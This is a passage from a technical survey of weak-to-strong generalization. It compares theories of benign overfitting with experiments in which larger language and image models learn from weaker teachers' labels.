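Oh and colleagues simulated the model with the proportions above, d = 2,000, E = 16, H = 12.25 and a student with 50 filters. Their teacher, trained on 5,000 true labels, was right 85.1% of the time, almost exactly the 85% the theory predicts.

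| Weak labels | Q | Student's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Ends above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Almost perfect early on, then falls |

The outcomes follow the predicted order, but the benign overfitting in the middle row occurred outside the range the theorem covers. At these settings, the data-scarce regime requires far fewer than 114 labels, while Q does not reach 1 until about 148. Ignoring the unspecified constants, no number of labels satisfies both conditions. Increasing the dimension d would not help, because both limits grow in proportion to it. The theorem requires hard signals strong enough to make p_b²H² much larger than (2p_e + p_b)E, but here the first is 13.5 and the second is 17.6.

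Another experiment used altered pictures of handwritten digits. To make the digits 4 to 9 hard, they were dimmed to 2% of their brightness, and each picture's border was replaced with noise. Each input was a pair of digits that were both odd or both even, and the task was to say which. A small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels taught a larger convolutional one. The table shows averages over five runs, with the standard deviation of the student's accuracy in the last column.

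| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 1.3 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 2.7 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 1.2 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory suggests. The runs vary so much that only the gain at 1,000 labels is clear, and the later decline could be chance. The teacher was also nonlinear, so unlike a linear teacher, it was not bound to fail on the hard digits.

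Neither experiment compares the student with a lazy one. In the theory, a filter learns either a hard signal or its negative, depending on which of the two it responded to at random initialization. A linearized student with the same initial responses could also treat the two separately. The theorem therefore shows that benign overfitting is possible when the first layer trains, but not that it requires the features to change.

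### The same boundaries as in the linear model

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the boundaries match those of the linear student with two levels of variance. The strength H replaces λ (the variance of the favored features relative to the rest), and p_b replaces ρ (the teacher's overlap with the truth).

| | Linear student | Convolutional student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels needed | d/(ρ²λ²) | d/(p_b²H²) |
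| Signals start to dominate the fit | d/λ | d/[(2p_e + p_b)E] for easy signals, d/(p_bH) for hard ones |
| Too few labels | Accuracy tends to 50% | Error stays above 0.12p_h |
| More than enough labels | Error shrinks like 1/ratio | Error shrinks exponentially in ratio² |

The first row assumes that the linear student's contamination comes mainly from its low-variance features. In the second row, the boundary for the linear student is the condition u < q + r from the theorem for almost random teachers, and the counterpart for the feature-learning student is the data-scarce regime. Beyond this boundary, both kinds of student can lose their advantage if they go on to fit every label.

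The last two rows differ because their data differ. The convolutional student can still use easy signals, so its accuracy does not drop to chance. Its signals also have a fixed length, so it avoids the slow improvement that Gaussian features cause in the linear student.

### What a pretrained student already knows

The convolutional student starts from small random weights, but a pretrained student may start with features that its teacher lacks. In Moniri and Hassani's nonlinear model, the target function is the sum of an easy function of one direction and a hard function of another. The easy function has an overall linear trend, which a single gradient step can detect, and the hard one has none. After one step from random weights, the teacher has learned only the easy direction. The student's first layer already contains the hard direction, and one step on the weak labels adds the easy one.

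Moniri and Hassani compare training on weak labels to conversation in an unfamiliar language, where the teacher supplies vocabulary and grammar and the student already knows how to reason. Their theorem is about the directions in the first layer and does not compare the teacher's and student's errors. They also warn that too much training on weak labels could make the student forget the hard direction.

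Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less prior information and allow many training steps. The target function is a sum of tasks, each depending on one direction, and the teacher has specialized in one task. The student's prior information about each task is only an s-dimensional subspace that contains its direction. How hard a direction is to find depends on the information exponent k, the degree of the lowest-order trend in the function. From a random start in d dimensions, ordinary one-pass gradient descent needs about d^(k−1) examples when k is above 2, while the student needs about s^(3/2).

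With d = 10,000, s = 100 and k = 4, that is a trillion examples compared with a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. The reduction comes partly from drawing nearly all inputs from the right subspace and partly from a nonlinear transformation of the weak labels that makes the direction easier to detect. The student finds the taught direction no more accurately than its teacher did, so its advantage must come from still being able to do the other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, made the same student forget tasks whose directions were similar to the taught one.

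### Is pretraining necessary?

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining is essential. It uses a single-index model, in which the truth is f(v*·x) for a known nonlinear function f and an unknown direction v*. The teacher and student both use f. The teacher's direction is partly wrong, and the student adjusts its own direction in a single pass over fresh weak labels. The student never fits its labels exactly, so this is not a model of benign overfitting.

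The function f has no linear or quadratic trend, so k is at least 3. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the true direction. Adapting an earlier result, Yao and colleagues show that the student makes no progress from such a start if the number of examples is proportional to d, even with true labels. This result applies only to one training method and to that amount of data. By Awano and Suzuki's count, about d² examples would be enough when k = 3. If d is 1,000, that is about a million examples instead of a few thousand.

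Principal component analysis stands in for pretraining. The inputs have extra variance λ along one direction, which is correlated with v*, and the student starts from an estimate of that direction. The weak labels determine only which end of it is positive. With N unlabelled inputs, the estimate is informative if λ exceeds √(d/N), the same scale as the threshold for linear classification.

Once the student's correlation with the truth exceeds some value τ, the weak labels pull it towards v* with a strength of at least μ, apart from a bias of at most φ caused by the teacher. The student then stays in this region. The bound on its expected squared distance from v* starts at 2 − 2τ and moves towards

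7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ sets the step size and G measures the noise in the gradients.

This bound cannot show that training on weak labels brings the student closer to v* than its teacher. The teacher fits its own labels perfectly, so the pull is zero at the teacher's direction. If that direction lies inside the region, φ/μ must be at least the teacher's distance from v*, and the last term of the bound alone is at least twice the square of that distance. If it lies outside, the student was already closer to v* than the teacher before training on any weak labels.

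A gain is still possible because the student's starting direction and the teacher can be wrong in different ways. If both have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth and their errors are unrelated, the direction halfway between them has a correlation of 0.88. A student moving from one to the other can pass close to this halfway direction, but with enough training it ends at the teacher.

In the synthetic runs, students that started with a correlation of 0.7 or more quickly overtook their teacher, levelled off, and then slowly worsened towards the teacher's error. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook it. The useful region extended to about 50 degrees from the truth, while the proof guarantees between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, depending on f.

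Yao and colleagues claim that language models need pretraining in practice to show gains, but acknowledge that other models show them without it. Examples are the convolutional student above and the random-feature students of Medvedev and colleagues. Yao and colleagues tested their claim on 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, two open language models. The teachers were models from the same families with about a billion parameters, and the tasks were to judge which responses were more helpful or more harmless. The earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 from Pythia, did worse than their teacher. Later ones overtook it, and their accuracy then fluctuated around a steady level.

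These students trained only a linear output layer on frozen features, for one pass over the data. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining has to supply good features, but it did not test how features change during fine-tuning. The teacher also stayed the same for every student checkpoint, so the earliest "strong" students were large networks that had learned very little. Yao and colleagues found that the accuracy of a linear classifier on a checkpoint's features predicted the checkpoint's success as a student, explaining about 90% of the variation for Pythia on the harmlessness task. This is unsurprising, since the student was itself a linear classifier on those features.

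## What fine-tuned language models do with weak labels

Fine-tuned language models often outperform the weaker models that label their training data. Benign overfitting is one possible reason, but the experiments do not confirm or rule it out because they did not measure how many of the teacher's mistakes the students had memorized.

### The original experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The smallest were roughly as capable as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the largest was GPT-4 itself, with about ten million times as much pretraining compute. Each teacher learned from one set of true labels and then labelled a separate set for the student. Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

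(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

Here the strong model is a copy of the student trained on true labels. The measure is 0% if the student only matches its teacher and 100% if it does as well as the strong model.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
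| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions and less of it on chess. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it. But in the detailed results, the median recovery was only about 25% for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

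For that pair, adding a term to the loss raised the median to nearly 80%. The term rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. The training target then mixes the weak label with the student's own current answer, so the student can fit the target exactly without fitting the weak labels.

GPT-4 had probably seen similar questions during pretraining, which could make the gains look too large. An experiment with image models avoided this problem because their pretraining used no labels. It trained an output layer on top of a newer network's features, using labels from an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the same network trained on true labels.

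### Replications on open models

In 2024 the research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models. The teacher was Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. The student outperformed its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. EleutherAI trained its standard student with the confidence term, but the term seems to have mattered little. Students trained with it did better than students trained with the plain loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average difference was not statistically significant.

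On mathematics problems, the gains from plain fine-tuning vary widely. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compares plain fine-tuning with a method designed to reduce overfitting to wrong weak labels. The teacher and strong model accuracies in this table are derived from the paper's other figures. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

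| Models and task | Teacher | Student, plain training | Student, new method | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 11.0% | 18.2% | 35.2% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

The plain student outperforms its teacher by 0.4 to 14 percentage points. In three of the four rows, the new method also beats training on the true labels, so training the strong model on true labels does not set an upper limit on a student's performance.

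A more accurate teacher does not always improve the student. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), which repeats the original method as a baseline, very small teachers from the GPT-2 family became more accurate without making their larger students better at generalizing from easy questions to hard ones.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, again found that predicting people's preferences is hard. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on small Qwen models, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents then took five days to find a method that recovered 97%.

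One of the agents' methods discarded the half of the examples whose weak labels agreed least with the structure of the student's features. Another replaced the weak labels with estimates that combined them with the student's predictions, so neither method fit all the original weak labels. When Wen and colleagues applied the second method to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was half a percentage point, within the noise.

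### Do students memorize the weak labels?

A fine-tuned language model has far more adjustable weights than training examples. Even EleutherAI's students, which trained only small added matrices (a method called LoRA), had more than a million adjustable weights. A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to stop a student from fitting its weak labels exactly. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that reach nearly perfect training accuracy even when many of their labels are random.

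But the students in the main experiments trained only briefly:

| Experiment | Passes over the data | Form of the weak labels | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language questions | 2 | Probabilities | Yes, using held-out weak labels |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | 5 | Single moves | No |
| Burns and colleagues, preferences | 1 | Probabilities | No |
| EleutherAI, language questions | Up to 3 | Probabilities | Yes, using held-out weak labels |

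The results of these experiments don't include how often the student repeats its teacher's mistakes on the training inputs. Burns and colleagues measured agreement only on test inputs, where the student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. The student had therefore learned some of the teacher's mistakes as patterns that carried over to new inputs.

Measuring how often the student agrees with its teacher on training inputs and on new ones would help to distinguish memorization from imitation. A student that overfits benignly repeats nearly all of its teacher's mistakes on the training inputs and far fewer on new ones. One that has learned to imitate its teacher repeats them about equally often on both. A student that has learned to predict the true labels, and has memorized no weak ones, agrees with the weak labels only as often as the teacher is right.

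*From Linear to Nonlinear* provides the training half of this comparison, showing how many of the weak labels its small convolutional student fitted. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted all of them. With 20,000, the student was most accurate on new inputs when it matched only about as many training labels as the teacher had got right. Its accuracy then fell as it fitted more of them. Similar curves for language models would show whether their gains appear before or after memorization.

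### Overfitting without memorization

The preference experiment shows that a student can overfit to its teacher without memorizing any particular label. Burns and colleagues trained these students for a single pass over the data. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of that pass. Since no example had been repeated, the student must have been learning a pattern in the teacher's mistakes.

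Burns and colleagues also estimated the effect of stopping training at the ideal point, which they chose by accuracy on true test labels. Compared with training to the end, this raised the recovered gap by about 5 percentage points on preferences and about 15 on the language questions. On the language questions, it was about 10 points better than stopping according to held-out weak labels, because those labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. The estimates for ideal stopping are slightly too high because they take the best of many noisy measurements.

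How well a student learns from weak labels depends on the kind of mistakes in them as well as the number. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate. When they flipped labels at random, the students often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the students learned the mistakes quickly. With labels from a real teacher, the students often improved early in training and then got worse. This agrees with the linear models, in which random errors average out but errors along a prominent feature do not.

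They also tested an extreme case by adding the teacher's answer to every question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from about 80% to about 5% with it. In linear-model terms, the added answer is a prominent feature that predicts the weak labels perfectly, so the student copies it.

Mistakes in weak solutions to reasoning problems also do harm. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) compares students trained on all of a teacher's solutions with students trained only on those that reach the correct final answer:

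| Teacher | All solutions | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.4% | 54.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 29.0% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 67.6% |

The students trained on filtered data did better despite having fewer examples, so learning from the wrong solutions was not benign. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of label errors, because filtering also removes many problems that were hard for the teacher.

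### More weak labels

Each example in the preference experiment was new, so the student's accuracy during training also shows the effect of adding weak labels, apart from any effect of changing the learning rate. Accuracy rose at first and then fell as the student trained on more labels.

Busbridge and colleagues found in much larger experiments for *Distillation Scaling Laws* that too many teacher labels erase the student's advantage, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports. Their language models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and learned to predict text from a teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or word fragment). One set of runs used 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their teachers could reach a lower loss than the teacher on real text, but with enough tokens the student's loss rose again and eventually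 matched the teacher's.

Busbridge and colleagues explain only why the student ends up with the same loss as the teacher. A larger student can represent the teacher's function, and with enough examples it learns to match the teacher everywhere in the data. They say this does not explain how the student outperforms the teacher before it learns to match it.

The experiment's design also weakens the result as evidence for the interpolation theory. The students started from random weights instead of a pretrained model, and they trained mostly on text they had not seen before. A student that sees more tokens also trains for more steps, and the results on early stopping predict the same rise and fall, because a student copies more of its teacher's errors as it trains longer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train students on different numbers of labels, each until it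 has fitted its labels.

The scaling law in the paper does not predict when the advantage disappears. It gives the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a second term:

student's loss = teacher's loss + a positive amount that depends on both models and the number of tokens

This formula implies that no student can outperform its teacher, but some of the measured students did. The formula's errors are at most about 1%, so it can fit the data well and still miss such small gains.

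### Larger students

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their teacher's mistakes on new inputs, even though a larger student could fit those mistakes more easily. This held for language questions, chess and preferences. The trend was especially clear on questions the teacher got wrong.

Benign overfitting may explain why larger students repeat fewer of the teacher's mistakes, since a larger model may have more low-variance features to absorb them. But a larger model is also more likely to have learned the right answer during pretraining, and it would then repeat fewer mistakes even if it memorized nothing during fine-tuning.

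The chess results fit neither explanation neatly. Larger students again agreed less with their teachers, but they recovered a smaller share of the gap. Burns and colleagues partly fixed this by training a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling new puzzles for the next. The same approach helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on preferences.

### What the student knew beforehand

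Most of the linear students start from zero, but a pretrained student already makes predictions before fine-tuning. Li and Cai point out that these initial predictions add an offset to linear theories of the student, and that the offset has to be treated separately. The projection formula for regression shows the offset's effect.

As before, let β be the true weights, β + e the teacher's weights and P the projection onto the span of the m new inputs. A student that starts from the weights w₀ and fits all the weak labels ends with the weights

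w₀ + P(β + e − w₀)

The student keeps its own error outside the span and takes on the teacher's error inside it. If all d features have variance 1, the average result is

student's error = (1 − m/d) × (its error before training) + (m/d) × (teacher's error)

Suppose the untrained student has an error of 0.4, the teacher has an error of 0.8, and there are half as many labels as features. Training on the weak labels then raises the student's error to 0.6, which is still lower than the teacher's. With unequal variances, the trained student can outperform both the teacher and the untrained student if the teacher is mostly right in the directions where the untrained student is wrong and the span of the new inputs is weighted toward those directions.

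The student's performance before fine-tuning is therefore an important baseline. On chess, Burns and colleagues found that students with very weak teachers sometimes did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. On seven sets of language questions, they also prompted models with five weakly labeled examples instead of fine-tuning them. For the largest models, this worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. These models needed very few weak labels, and because prompting did not change their weights, they could not memorize the teacher's mistakes there.

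The results of Wen and colleagues are consistent with this. A method that relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions worked for chat preferences and mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much less accurate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares the predictions of teachers and untrained students for 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks, then measures how much each student gains from fine-tuning. According to Li and Cai's summary, the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other as well as on the teacher's accuracy. The linear theory leads to the same conclusion, because a student can correct its teacher only where their errors differ.

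### Is fine-tuning close to lazy training?

The results for linear students apply more directly to fine-tuning when it is lazy, meaning that the model stays close to its linearization. However, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study of language-model fine-tuning found cases where the linear approximation failed.

The paper makes fine-tuning lazy by adding a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. This keeps the derivatives nearly constant, but it also stops the student from fitting its labels exactly. For a linear model with squared error, the new training objective is

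sum of squared training errors + λ‖w − w₀‖²

This is ridge regression on the change in the weights, so the earlier results on penalized students are a better guide to such a model than the results on interpolation. As the penalty λ tends to zero, the linear student approaches the interpolating solution, but a real network might leave the lazy regime.

Using probabilities as labels simplifies the theory for lazy students. Hard labels push a logistic model's outputs towards infinity, but an output of about 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, fits a label of 80% exactly. A linear student that starts from zero and trains long enough therefore converges to the minimum-norm interpolator of the teacher's log-odds. The weak labels are then real-valued scores, as in the regression models, even if the student is finally measured by accuracy.

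Penalties have helped less in these experiments than one might expect from the linear theory. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and LoRA, and found no significant improvement. They suggest that penalties might matter more for students that fit the weak labels better. Ordinary weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero instead of their pretrained values, so it can erase useful knowledge along with the teacher's mistakes.

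Repeated self-training did not consistently improve performance either. EleutherAI used its student to relabel the training set, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and then repeated the procedure once. The earlier self-training results require new inputs in every round, but EleutherAI reused the same inputs, so its experiment does not test those results directly.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network itself stays fixed. It matches the linear theory more closely than fine-tuning does, because its features cannot change. Burns and colleagues compared probes on the final layer with fine-tuned models, averaged over several sets of language questions:

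| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

The difference between 72% and 82% shows that a model restricted to its output layer misses part of what fine-tuning can learn. The middle row shows that training on weak labels made the right answer easier to read from the final layer. The student in that row also did noticeably better than the same fine-tuned model with its original output, so the fine-tuned model's activations contained correct information that its original answers did not reflect.

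The improvement from 72% to 78% could still occur under lazy training. In a lazy network, many activations can each change slightly in a coordinated way, and a probe can add up these small changes. To test for laziness directly, researchers would need to compare the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its linear approximation.

Probes can also fail to meet the theory's other assumptions. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations in each layer, so a probe on one layer has about 4,100 weights. With more training examples than that, the probe is not overparameterized and generally cannot fit arbitrary labels. EleutherAI trained its probes with a penalty, and Burns and colleagues stopped training theirs early.

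Burns and colleagues found the same broad patterns with probes as with fine-tuning, but EleutherAI's probes did poorly on many datasets. One likely reason for the difference is that Burns and colleagues used a probe as the teacher and compared probes with other probes, while EleutherAI trained its probes on labels from a fine-tuned teacher and compared them with fine-tuned students.

### The assumptions compared with practice

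The table compares six common assumptions with the evidence. Not every mathematical model makes all six.

| Assumption | Evidence from practice |
|---|---|
| Gaussian features | The language-model experiments did not test this. The formula of Wu, Chen and colleagues predicted errors well on handwritten digits, but for random features instead of learned ones. |
| The true label depends on one feature | Probes with true labels reached 72%, against 82% for fine-tuning, so the label is only partly linear in the final layer (Burns and colleagues). |
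| The student's features include the teacher's | Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes on new inputs. When the question included the teacher's answer, the gain almost vanished (Burns and colleagues). |
| Exact fitting | Most students trained for one to five passes, often with early stopping. The studies do not report training accuracy on wrong labels. |
| Only the output layer trains | Fine-tuning usually changes many layers, and it made the right answer easier to read from the activations (Burns and colleagues). |
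| Squared loss | Language models usually train with cross-entropy, on probabilities or on single answers. |

Exact fitting is the most important of these assumptions, because benign overfitting can't explain the success of a student that never fits its teacher's mistakes.

### Predicted thresholds

The theories make their most specific predictions about how many weak labels or features a student needs, but none of the language-model experiments tested such a threshold. Wu and Sahai checked theirs only in simulations, as did Zeinalpour and Najafi. Busbridge and colleagues observed a rise and fall with the predicted shape, but nobody calculated in advance where the turning points should be. Xue and colleagues came closest to such a test on fine-tuned language models, but their measure does not predict when a student will outperform its teacher.

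Researchers could test the theory directly with a frozen language model. They could use unlabelled text to estimate the variance of its activations along different directions, and a small set of true labels to estimate how the truth and the teacher's errors are spread across those directions. They could then calculate the range of weak-label counts in which the student should outperform the teacher, and train output layers on different numbers of weak labels until each fitted its labels exactly. If the student's advantage appeared and disappeared near the predicted counts, that would support the theory much more strongly than another average gain over the teacher. Repeating the test with all layers trainable would show how well the prediction holds under fine-tuning.
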